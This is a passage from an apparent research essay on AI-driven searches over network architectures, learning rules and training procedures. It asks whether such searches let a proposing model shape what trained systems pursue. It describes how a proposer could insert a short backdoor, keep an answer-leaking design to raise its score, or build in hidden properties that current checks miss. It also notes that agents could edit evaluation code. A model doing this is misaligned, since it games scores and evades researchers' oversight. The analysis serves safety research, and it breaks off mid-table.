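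The reply is also weaker when the search space is more expressive. Random mutation is unlikely to produce an elaborate hidden rule that brings no benefit until it is complete. But the rule can be short. The smallest backdoor that Langford and colleagues built took six extra lines of code, which a programmer or a language model can write in one step. The difficulty of reaching such designs by small random changes therefore offers little protection when either of them writes the candidates.

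## Language models that design architectures

A language model can write an architecture as a program instead of choosing from a fixed set of options, as in NAS-Bench-201. The program can contain any operation the model can express in code, so people no longer list the candidates in advance, though they can still choose the training objective and the score. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, ASI-Arch, which ran the search over 1,773 architectures used earlier as an example for counting bits.

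### Menus, slots and free code

Systems differ in how much freedom they give the model. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one system at each end of the range. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents spend 24 hours arranging existing building blocks into small networks, and the best designs are then scaled up to as many as 3 billion parameters. Two of the resulting designs were 2.4% and 3.8% more accurate than Llama 3.2, a standard transformer, on a set of language tasks. A conventional search over similar blocks, described in *Composer* (Acun, 2026), had gained up to about 2%.

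In AIRA-Design, 20 agents write new attention mechanisms as code. Their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two long-text tasks, so more freedom did not necessarily produce better designs. The agents also write training scripts, which takes them beyond architecture. Other systems go further. ASI-Evolve also searches for learning algorithms, and some agents rewrite the code of agents.

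*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a compromise in which a language model writes one good design and divides it into slots with interchangeable parts. A conventional search then looks for the best combination of parts. The search space is as bounded as one designed by a person, but the language model designs it.

In all these systems, people can still hold the test constant. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), for example, keeps the task, evaluator and metric fixed, and its instructions to the model list hard limits such as a parameter budget.

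### One cycle of ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch searches for better forms of linear attention. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles. ASI-Arch starts from DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture that updates its memory by correcting what it has stored. Each cycle of the search has five steps.

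1. **Proposal.** The system picks one of the ten best designs so far as a parent, and four from ranks 11 to 50 as further examples. A language model reads summaries of past designs and three relevant notes from a library based on about 100 research papers. It then writes the code for a new layer, with a rationale.
2. **Checks.** The system finds the five most similar earlier rationales, and a language model decides whether the new idea is really different. Automated analysis and a second model then look for faults in the code. Designs that fail go back for revision.
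3. **Training.** The system trains a network of 20 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and tests it on up to 500 questions per benchmark. If the code crashes, a debugging agent repairs it.
4. **Analysis.** A language model compares the result with those of the parent and other close relatives, to work out which change made the difference.
5. **Memory.** The results and the analysis go into a shared database. After every 50 new entries, the system updates its list of the 50 best designs.

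The proposing model can rewrite the layer but not the network's overall configuration, the data or the loss, so training still sets the weights using an objective that people chose.

Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the first filter. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of them with 340 million parameters and kept 105 that beat the human baselines. They then trained the top five with 1.3 billion parameters. The best one averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet.

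Eight of those benchmarks had guided the search and six were new. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the search benchmarks but only 0.29 on the new ones, where one finalist scored slightly below DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come from overfitting to the search benchmarks. The gain on the new benchmarks supports a real improvement, but the drop suggests that part of the original gain was specific to the search benchmarks.

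The checks and the memory also seem to matter. Xu and colleagues gave the same language model 120 attempts each in ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system. The model produced usable designs in 37.4% of attempts with ASI-Arch and 8.3% with OpenEvolve.

### A judge inside the score

ASI-Arch ranks its candidates by

S = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J],

where Δ_loss and Δ_benchmark = the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark results, σ = a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and J = a mark from a language model. The judge considers complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty, and gives between 1 and 10 points, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1.

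The squashing function is a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which is steep near zero and almost flat for large values. If one unit of z stands for a 2% improvement, going from no improvement to 2% raises σ from 0.50 to 0.73, but going from 6% to 8% raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98. One extra point from the judge always adds 0.11 to J. The first 2% is therefore worth about two of the judge's points, while the step from 6% to 8% is worth only about a quarter of a point.

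In the actual run, the overall score grew more slowly after about 900 experiments, although losses and benchmark results kept improving. Xu and colleagues intended the judge's influence to grow, so that the search would favour principled and varied designs over small gains on the same tests. But this means the judge's subjective rating can decide which of two well-performing designs becomes a parent.

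People set this part of the score only indirectly, by writing the judge's instructions and giving it two reference scores, 5 for DeltaNet and 10 for Gated DeltaNet, a later human design. The judge's training also affects what it counts as elegant or novel. The reference scores are debatable, because in the 1.3-billion-parameter tests Gated DeltaNet predicted text slightly better than DeltaNet but had a lower benchmark average, 50.46% compared with DeltaNet's 51.04%.

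The judge's marks rose throughout the run. Xu and colleagues treat this as evidence of better designs, but the marks would also rise if the search were only learning to produce designs that the judge marks highly. This is less of a concern because the judge contributes at most a third of the score and the 105 retained designs also did well in measured tests at a larger scale.

A more recent system, described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026), uses 16 agents that all run on GPT-6 Astra. Language-model reviewers can reject a proposal before training, but the score afterwards depends only on measurements. The score is the average improvement in predicting text, answering common-sense questions and retrieving information from a long text, with each improvement scaled by how much that measure usually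 varies.

The choice of measurements still affects which designs the search selects. When Liu and colleagues scored designs only on text prediction, the winning design was much better on one prediction test but worse at common-sense questions and retrieval.

### How an architecture can see the answer

A language model learns by predicting the next token. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", it has to predict "Paris" from the words before it. Training processes the whole sentence at once, so "Paris" is already in memory. A causal mask normally stops each position from using later tokens.

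A program can break this rule by accident. Suppose a new layer averages each position with its neighbours on both sides. The position that has to predict "Paris" then receives information about "Paris", and training will find weights that copy it, because copying lowers the loss. DeltaNet's final loss of 4.57 in the small tests corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1%, while a network that copied perfectly would give it 100% and have a loss of zero.

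This is score gaming, whether or not anyone intended it. It can't happen when the search is limited to operations that all respect the mask, but it can when the search allows arbitrary code. ASI-Arch has three main safeguards.

- **Review of the code.** Before training, a language model checks that no position can use later tokens, and repairs the code if one can. It may overlook a leak in complicated code.
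- **A limit on the loss.** The system stops runs with an abnormally low loss and discards designs whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's.
- **Changing later tokens.** At 340 million parameters, a test changes the later tokens in a text and checks whether the network's internal values at earlier positions change. In a sound design they stay the same.

The loss limit catches only large leaks. If a design leaked the answer at one position in 20, its average loss would fall by about 5%, which is within the limit. The best genuine-looking result among the 105 designs was a loss about 6% below DeltaNet's, so a small leak could be mistaken for a discovery. The squashed score also limits the reward for leaking. Even a loss of zero would raise a design's overall score by at most a sixth compared with DeltaNet's.

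Changing later tokens is a more direct test because it checks for the forbidden influence itself, but it could still miss a leak that occurs only with unusual texts. A proof would cover those texts too. The label-tracking method that checks whether users' data mix in a batch could in principle provide one, using each token's position as its label. Xu and colleagues do not report how many leaks each safeguard caught.

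### Cheap tests that rank designs wrongly

Architecture searches had trouble with misleading scores long before language models wrote the candidates. One common way to save compute is weight sharing. The search trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, then tests each candidate with the weights it inherits.

Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020), in *To Share or Not To Share*, compared the rankings produced by these quick scores with the rankings after full training, using a catalogue of 423,000 image classifiers. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.24 across the whole catalogue. Recalculating some of the network's internal averages for each candidate raised the correlation to 0.56.

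A higher correlation did not always produce a better search. In one part of the catalogue, the correlation was 0.64, but the top-scoring candidate was 0.68 points further from the best network than the one random search found in the same time. Weight sharing had overrated a group of cells that began with a 3×3 convolution, most of which performed poorly after full training. In another part, it overrated cells with a skip connection from input to output. These cells were better on average, so overrating them helped the search.

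ASI-Arch avoids weight sharing, but its small-scale tests can also be misleading. With 20 million parameters, DeltaNet scored 50.4% and 52.6% on two benchmarks where guessing would give 50%. Of the 105 retained designs, the one with the best small-scale benchmark average beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that scale, but by only 1.28 points at 340 million parameters. The design that did best at the larger scale had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at the smaller one.

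The team of 16 agents produced a more extreme case. Its winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, the human-designed baseline. During the search, a retrieval test measured whether a network could retrieve a piece of information hidden in a long text. To save time, the test supplied the first token of the answer and corrected the network after every step. In the full test, the network had to write the whole answer itself.

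| Retrieval test | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| One task, quick test | 25.0% | 98.4% |
| Same task, full test | 19.2% | 1.0% |
| Average of all tasks, quick test | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| Average of all tasks, full test | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| Average of all tasks, full test, 1.3 billion parameters | 66.9% | 67.3% |

On the first task, Context-First DeltaNet looked almost perfect in the quick test but did far worse than the baseline in the full one, possibly because it could continue an answer but not start one. The larger network did not have this problem and scored 99.6% on the same task. At that scale, the design also did better than the baseline in text prediction and common-sense questions, so the search did find an improvement. But its large lead in retrieval came mostly from the way the quick test worked.

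### A false measurement, not an aim

In all these cases, the score does not accurately measure how well a network works. Weight sharing and quick tests apply the same flawed measurement to every candidate, and some candidates happen to benefit. When there is a leak, the candidate's own code causes the error.

The more a network relies on the leak, the less useful it is, because when it writes new text the next token does not exist yet and cannot be copied. Anyone who tries to use a badly affected network will notice the problem. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, remained skilful when the coin moved but ran to the wrong place. The leaking network does not steer towards any outcome across situations, so it has no aim in the sense used here. It learned to copy the next token because that was the easiest way to lower the loss that people had chosen.

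The failure still wastes compute and can lead researchers to publish false results. It can also spread, because a leaking design with a high score may become a parent of later designs, and the analysis may record its flaw as a useful idea. A longer search gives a rare flaw more chances to appear. A small leak is harder to notice than a large one because the network still works, though less well than its score suggests.

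If a language model wrote the leaking code by mistake, the only problem is a bad design. But if it kept the leak deliberately to raise the score, it was gaming the search, and the researchers should worry about what else it might do. The network would be equally useless in both cases, so the researchers cannot tell from the design alone which happened.

### What the proposer brings

A language model's tendencies can also influence the search through designs that work. The clearest evidence that the proposer affects the outcome comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave each of their 16 agents a text of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as adaptive memory or tracking uncertain quantities. They then repeated the search without these texts, keeping the language model, the score and the budget of 80 proposals the same.

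The best design scored 1.04 with the texts and 0.54 without them, on a scale where the baseline scores zero. The search was still improving at the 68th proposal with the texts, but stopped improving after the 22nd without them. Wiping the agents' private notes after each proposal also lowered the best score, to 0.56. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of these differences.

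The winning design is an example of this influence. An agent with a background in linear attention added the second memory, one with a background in adaptive filtering changed how strongly the network corrects that memory, and one with a background in prediction reversed the order in which the two memories update. The search used the score to select among these ideas, but it could only select from what the agents had proposed.

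Xu and colleagues found that ASI-Arch relied heavily on existing knowledge. They had a language model sort the ideas in all 1,773 designs by origin.

| Origin of ideas | All designs | 105 retained designs |
|---|---|---|
| Human research papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Analysis of earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| The model's own invention | 10.1% | 6.6% |

This is some reassurance that the proposer adds little that is foreign to human research. But the proposer also influences the designs by choosing which published ideas to combine, and people may not even control which ideas it can choose from. When Xu and colleagues replaced their hand-made library with one that GPT-5.5 compiled, the search did about as well. The best raw score was 2.55 with the new library and 2.52 with the original, a smaller difference than between two runs with the original library.

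Worse, a proposer could deliberately build unwanted behaviour into a design. ASI-Arch makes some forms of this difficult because a candidate replaces only the layer that passes information between positions. This layer receives numbers from trained weights and passes its results to other trained weights, which turn them into words. As with the labels in NAS-Bench-201, someone could swap two words throughout the data and the layer would work as before. So code that only does arithmetic on the numbers it receives cannot determine in advance what the model will say about a particular person or topic. Code that reads a file or the original text might be able to do so.

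Properties that do not depend on the meaning of words have no such protection. A proposer could favour designs that do more reasoning where people cannot see it, or whose memory lasts longer, and ASI-Arch's score would not penalise them. The checks could also miss a design that lets one user's text affect another's. They require the code to work with any number of texts at once, but a layer that averages across those texts at each position would meet this requirement and pass the test that changes later tokens. To catch it, engineers would have to change one text in a batch and see whether the results for the others change.

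None of these experiments shows a language model using a design to pass on an aim, and none tests for it. A direct test would run the same search with different proposers and compare the winning designs on properties the score doesn't measure, such as robustness and legibility. Any consistent difference would have to come from the proposers, since the score, data and training objective would be the same.

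## Search over learning rules

A search over learning rules looks for the procedure that changes a network's weights during training. A learning rule can break the separation between design and behaviour in ordinary use, while an architecture breaks it only in special cases, such as free constants or hidden code. The argument for architecture search relies on training to move the weights towards a minimum of the loss people wrote down. The learning rule controls that movement, so a search that can change the rule can change where the weights end up.

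### A rule that misses the stated optimum

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and people set the loss (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Gradient descent with a small step size α repeats the step

w ← w − α · 2(w − 1)

and settles at 1. Now suppose a search finds a rule that also pulls w towards zero with strength k:

w ← w − α · [2(w − 1) + 2kw].

The weight stops moving when the bracket equals zero, which happens at

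w = 1/(1 + k).

For k = 1, w settles at 0.5 instead of 1, and the stated loss stays at 0.25 however long training runs. In effect, the search added the term kw² to the loss people wrote, so the rule minimises (w − 1)² + kw².

A search would keep such a rule if it improved the score. If the training examples are noisy and the validation loss is (w − 0.5)², the rule with k = 1 gets a perfect score and plain gradient descent does not. Engineers often add the same pull by hand for this reason, and call it weight decay. But a discovered rule applies the same pull in every later task. If both the training and the validation loss of a new task are (w − 5)², w settles at 2.5, with a loss of 6.25.

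Some learning rules do not minimise any loss. For example, a rule that moves a pair of weights (x, y) in the direction (−y, x) pushes them round in a circle. No loss function has this as its downhill direction, because a loss cannot fall all the way round a circle and be back at its starting value. Looking for the loss behind a rule will therefore not always work.

If a learning rule pulls the weights towards certain values, those values are an objective in the sense that learning moves towards them, but they do not by themselves give the trained system an aim. Having small weights, for example, does not make a network steer towards any outcome. The concern is greater when a rule acts on something closer to behaviour, such as the probability of an action.

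### Pulls in real optimisers

*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) found a pull of this kind in a learned optimiser, a neural network that replaces gradient descent's fixed rule for updating weights. For each weight, the network receives the gradient, the weight's current value and some running averages. It outputs two numbers, a and b, and the weight changes by exp(a) · b. An outer loop trained the optimiser on about 6,000 small tasks, scoring it by validation loss.

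The researchers then ran it on the loss ½(x − y)², which is zero wherever x equals y. Starting from (3, 1), Adam, a standard human-designed optimiser, goes to the nearest such point, (2, 2). The learned optimiser also approached the line of solutions, but it drifted along it to (0, 0), as if someone had added a penalty on the size of the weights. The loss is zero at both points, so the difference can't be seen from the loss.

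Gradient descent leaves a weight that never affects the loss at its starting value. This learned optimiser can change such a weight, so the learning rule can set values that the data do not determine.

Lion, an optimiser found by a search over programs in 2023, limits the size of the weights instead of pulling on them as the learned optimiser does. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) shows that, with suitable starting values, no weight ends up larger in size than 1/λ, where λ is the optimiser's weight-decay setting. On the loss (w − 1)², Lion with λ = 2 settles at 0.5, as does the rule with k = 1. With λ = 0.5 the limit is 2, so Lion can reach the optimum at w = 1. Anyone who knows about the limit can allow for it, but it is not part of the loss.

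### AutoML-Zero

An early search went further and gave the learner no training loss at all. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, searched over complete learning algorithms written as short programs. Each program had three parts:

- Setup gives the memory its starting values.
- Predict reads an example and produces an answer.
- Learn then sees the correct label and may change the memory.

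The programs could use 65 operations, all typically learned by the end of high school. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. The evolutionary search began with empty programs. Each cycle removed the oldest program in a population, copied the best of about ten others chosen at random, and made a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction. Even for a trivial task, good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹², so the researchers built software that tested thousands of programs per second on each processor core.

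Evolution rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent when given data that small random networks had labelled. It found programs that outperformed such networks on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and used known techniques such as normalised gradients and averaged weights. It also adapted programs to their tasks. For example, it added noise that resembled dropout, a standard way to prevent overfitting, when examples were scarce.

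The safety argument's third premise is that people set both the training objective and the score. Here they set only the score, which was the validation loss, and the search determined what Learn moved the memory towards. It is mildly reassuring that the search produced a familiar method, although the tasks were tiny and people wanted only correct labels from the programs.

### DiscoRL

In reinforcement learning, the rule must determine more because no label gives the correct action. A human-designed rule typically trains the agent to predict its future reward, then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than predicted. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a search could find alternatives to such basic concepts. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published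 in *Nature*, ran such a search on a large scale. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, is itself a neural network, called the meta-network.

The inner loop trains an agent as follows.

1. The agent acts in its environment. At every step it puts out a policy π, which gives each action a probability, and a list of predictions y with no preset meaning. It also makes some ordinary predictions, such as the value of an action.
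2. The meta-network reads a stretch of the agent's experience, including its rewards and its own predictions, and issues a target π̂ for the policy and a target ŷ for the predictions.
3. The agent's weights θ change so that its outputs move closer to the targets. Leaving out the ordinary predictions, the loss is D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y), where D measures how far apart two outputs are.

If an agent moves left with 50% probability and the meta-network sets the target at 70%, training makes moving left more likely. In a human-designed rule, a known formula would connect that increase to the rewards. In DiscoRL, the increase can depend on any of the meta-network's inputs, including predictions whose meaning nobody chose.

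The outer loop starts with a random meta-network, which amounts to a random learning rule. Hundreds of agents can learn in parallel, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates the return Jᵢ of each agent, meaning the total reward it collects, and works out how a small change in the meta-network's weights η would have changed that return by way of the agent's weights:

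η ← η + β · average over i of (∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ)(∂θᵢ/∂η),

where β is a step size. Every number in the meta-network can change at every step. The outer loops that Byrnes had in mind worked very differently, and DiscoRL is evidence against his expectation that people would go on inventing learning algorithms directly.

Oh and colleagues discovered two versions of the rule. They used 57 Atari games to discover Disco57, and added the 16 ProcGen games and the 30 DMLab-30 tasks to discover Disco103. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 123,000 core-hours.

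On Atari, whose games were used for discovery, agents trained with the discovered rule outperformed agents trained with the best human-designed rules. This shows how well the search optimised its score. Tests on unseen benchmarks are better evidence of transfer. Disco57 did well on ProcGen and DMLab-30 without adjustment, and both versions did well on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which look quite different from Atari and have other sets of actions. Adding more and harder environments to discovery improved the rule, which also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it.

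Oh and colleagues then examined what the free predictions had come to represent, and found that they identified events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. An agent that predicts high entropy is in effect predicting that it will soon favour no action strongly. Luo points out that this analysis covered Disco57, and that nobody had examined the memory Disco103 keeps from one update to the next.

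### Rules written by language models

Language models now write learning rules as code, including rules for training other language models. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, set such a system to improve on GRPO, a common rule for training models to reason. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives each answer an advantage,

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

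Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The search could change how the rule computes advantages and gradients. It left the rewards for correct answers as people had set them, unlike searches that write the reward function.

One of the rules it found compares each answer's reward with that of every other answer in the group, limits the size of each difference with the function tanh, and averages the results. For example, a group might contain eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

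| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of a correct answer, GRPO | Advantage of a correct answer, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 0.76 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

GRPO gives a lone success 2.65 times as much weight as each of four successes, while the new rule gives it 1.75 times as much. Both rules use the same reward, but hard problems shape the model less under the new one. The new rule also randomly ignores some of the words that most influence an update, so that the model doesn't depend on particular keywords. Another discovered rule makes training steadier by capping the size of each update, but it doesn't limit the update's direction.

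Over 300 rounds, ten rules beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters. Only three of them kept that advantage across all the tests on a model with 14 billion. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems for GRPO and three of the five rules that Xu and colleagues list.

| Rule | Math500 | AMC32 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.0% | 67.5% | 20.0% | 45.9% |
| Algorithm 1 | 85.6% | 80.0% | 31.7% | 51.0% |
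| Algorithm 3 | 84.8% | 77.5% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Algorithm 5 | 82.0% | 72.5% | 20.0% | 45.6% |

The largest gain is 12.5 points on AMC32. All the AMC32 scores are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test has 40 problems and that the gain is five more correct answers. The consistent gains of the better rules are stronger evidence than any single score. As in ASI-Arch, the score that guided the search also included marks from a language model, but here they were added to the accuracy without the squashing function.

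Other systems start from standard rules. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a search in which a language model edits the code of three well-known reinforcement learning algorithms. Some edited versions completed tasks that the originals had failed. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that also runs directly over update rules and treats each one as a different algorithm.

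*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lets the searching agents change themselves too. A task agent edits the code of a learnable optimiser, in which a small neural network controls an evolutionary search for the minimum of a function. A hyper agent edits both the task agent's instructions and its own. These optimisers solve numerical problems and do not train large networks, but the search method could apply to other learning rules.

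Scores in this experiment run from 0 for no progress to 1 for reaching the true minimum. On held-out test functions, the starting optimiser averaged 0.883, the best earlier learnable optimiser 0.894 and the evolved one 0.967. Yu and colleagues describe this as a 121.7% improvement, a figure that compares the two optimisers' leads over the weakest method tested. The biggest jump during the search, from 0.918 to 0.971, came after the hyper agent told the task agent to give the network information about its progress and to combine different optimisers.

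The agents can edit the training and evaluation code, so they could in principle raise the score by changing how the system measures it. But the evolved optimiser also did well on other kinds of problem, including planning paths for drones, which suggests the improvement is real.

### What the returns still bound

For DiscoRL, the score is the average return of the agents that the rule trains in the discovery environments. A high score shows that the rule can train agents to earn high returns there. Selecting for this score also limits hidden objectives, because if the rule steers agents toward another objective in a way that greatly reduces their reward, the score falls and the outer loop will tend to remove that influence.

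Small pulls are much harder to remove. In the example with one weight, the pull raises the loss from zero to (k/(1 + k))². For k = 1 that is 0.25, but for k = 0.01 it is only about 0.0001, which random variation between training runs could easily hide. A weak pull hardly matters when the loss has a single clear minimum. But a loss like ½(x − y)² is minimized wherever x = y, and there even the weakest pull leads to (0, 0) if training lasts long enough. So a pull that barely changes the score can still determine which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

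The guarantee for similar environments is also weak, because each environment counts as one example. If a finished rule were tested on 103 new environments, drawn at random from one source and scored between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Real benchmarks are not random samples, and the agents may later work in environments unlike any in the benchmarks.

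Returns are least informative about what the agents come to pursue in other environments. The environments behind Disco103 include CoinRun, a ProcGen game in which agents that run to the right earn the same return as agents that seek the coin. The outer loop therefore does not favour rules that produce coin-seekers. If running to the right is easier to learn, the outer loop may even select a rule that encourages it, because agents that learn faster collect more reward.

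Agents can learn an unintended goal under a human-designed rule too. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with a standard rule, and the agents learned to run to the right instead of going to the coin. When a search finds the rule, however, engineers can no longer read from a formula how rewards change behaviour. If the rule favours certain goals, that bias can also appear in every agent it trains, whereas a quirk of one network affects only that network. Researchers could test whether the rule affects which goal agents learn by moving the coin and comparing agents trained with Disco103 to agents trained with a standard rule.

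An experiment with teams shows how a rising return can hide a decline in an individual agent. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, had agents learn with Disco103 next to partners that were also learning. They tested every pairing of the agent and its partner, each before and after training. With J₀₀ for the return of the untrained pair, J₁₁ for the trained pair, and J₁₀ for the trained agent with the untrained partner, they compared two changes:

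- the change in the team, J₁₁ − J₀₀;
- the change in the agent alone, J₁₀ − J₀₀.

In short runs of a navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07, but the agent's own contribution fell by 0.12. The partner's learning and the way the two had adapted to each other accounted for more than the whole gain. A search that scored only the team's return would have recorded this as an improvement.

MAPPO, a standard human-designed rule for teams, also did poorly with unfamiliar partners in these experiments. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with it averaged 18.5 points with their usual partner and 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained with Disco103, the discovered rule, averaged 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. After eight times as much training on the navigation task, Disco103 gained more than MAPPO with unfamiliar partners. The hidden decline came from the choice of score,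 which would mislead a search over any kind of rule.

### Inspecting a rule

Defenders of rule search can reply that a discovered rule is easier to check than the networks it trains. One rule can train thousands of agents, so studying it carefully can tell researchers something about all of them. Researchers can also run the rule on toy tasks where they know the right answer, as Metz and colleagues did with a task whose solutions form a line. Their test took very little compute and revealed a pull that no benchmark score had shown.

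Rules written as code are the easiest to inspect. Real and colleagues note that an equation or program can be easier to interpret and transfer than a set of learned numbers. The search in *RLDISCOVER* repeatedly found readable mechanisms, such as value targets that change as training progresses. Researchers can also turn a learned rule into a readable one. Luo recalls that researchers on Discovered Policy Optimisation analysed a learned rule and then wrote a short formula that engineers can use in place of the network that inspired it.

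When the learning rule is a neural network, researchers have to work out its mechanisms from experiments. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) describes such experiments on optimisers trained on three simple tasks, each free of random noise and solvable within a couple of hundred steps.

Luo did the same for Disco103, using small games such as Catch, in which the agent catches a falling object. Disco103 has an internal memory that lasts from one update to the next. With the memory working, agents learned Catch well whether Luo multiplied the rewards by 0.001 or by 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

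In another test, Luo gave the rule a memory from training with rewards a million times larger than the new agent's. The agent scored 0.02 if the memory then stayed fixed and 0.53 if it could adapt, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. With a memory from training on rewards of the right size, the agent scored about 0.9 in both cases.

These experiments support the reply because they show how the rule works and under what conditions it fails. They also show why a few quick tests are not enough. Disco103's targets depend on its memory, and therefore on everything that happened earlier in training, so a rule that behaves well with a new agent may behave differently after a million updates.

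Moving from toy tasks to realistic ones is also difficult. All 30 of Luo's runs on the full Atari version of Pong stayed close to the lowest possible score, so they could not show what the memory does there. Every test in the audit measured how well agents learned, so none would have detected a rule that makes agents competent at the wrong goal.

A learned rule can also change its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022) report in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* that learned optimisers often become unstable on tasks unlike those they were trained on, even after training on thousands of tasks. They analysed when the weights settle and when they diverge, and used the results to build a more stable optimiser that worked on tasks far from its training set. Their approach is a step towards searching only among rules with proven properties, but the safety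 argument depends on a different property from stability, since the rule that pulls w to 0.5 is also stable.

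## Search over training procedures

A search can change what a learner pursues just by choosing which partly trained learners continue, even if the loss, the rewards and the learning rule stay as people wrote them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with learners that behaved as intended under plain training but often stopped doing so once an outer loop selected among them.

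Krueger and colleagues studied systems whose outputs affect the data they receive later. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. But a news recommender scored on click prediction can gain accuracy by changing who its readers are and what they like. Krueger and colleagues regard this as cheating, although the accuracy looks just as good as if the recommender had become better at predicting clicks.

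### Incentives that a learner does not act on

Krueger and colleagues describe an incentive in three stages.

- It is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually does it.

Every classifier has an incentive to memorise the answers to its test. Engineers hide that incentive by keeping the test data out of training. The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away if some readers are easier to predict than others. Training that ignores how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's readers hides this incentive. Even when training reveals an incentive, the system may not act on it, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too difficult.

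A behaviour can still happen by accident when the incentive for it is hidden. Hiding the incentive also gives the recommender no reason to keep readers' opinions fixed, which Krueger and colleagues count as an advantage because good arguments should be able to change people's minds. The danger is that engineers may unknowingly depend on the incentive staying hidden, then reveal it by changing the training procedure.

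### A dilemma against one's own past

To test for this, the researchers built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 1/2 now and reduces the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers trained the agents to value only the present reward, so an agent that learns as intended should defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here, despite its name, because it means giving up reward now to improve one's later situation, which is the kind of influence the test is meant to detect.

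The agent has a single weight, which sets its probability p of cooperating. Its expected reward at one step is

(1 if it cooperated last time, otherwise 0) − p/2 − 1/2.

The last action is already fixed, so training on the present reward can only improve matters by lowering p. But an agent that keeps the same p from step to step will have cooperated last time with probability p, and its average reward is

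p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2.

This rises with p, so a procedure that ranks agents by the rewards they collect can favour cooperators, even though training pushes every agent towards defection.

### Copying weights as well as settings

Population-based training, which dates from 2017, is such a procedure. It trains many learners in parallel and repeats four steps:

1. Train every learner for an interval of T steps.
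2. Measure how well each one performs.
3. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their weights and their settings, such as the learning rate.
4. Change the settings of all the learners slightly at random, but leave their weights alone.

Krueger and colleagues used the outer loop to tune the learning rate, scoring each agent by its reward on the last step of the interval. Agents almost never learned to cooperate without the outer loop, but large populations often did with it, especially when the intervals were short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy that agent.

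With T = 2, even a lone cooperator among defectors can win. It earns −1 on its first step but 0 on its second, when the defectors earn −1/2, so the outer loop copies it. Cooperation also persisted with T = 1, even though the outer loop's horizon is then no longer than the agents'. This happens because an agent's current policy is correlated with its last action. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperators that change only by copying, one of which starts to defect. The reward table gives the following results at each step.

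| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2 |
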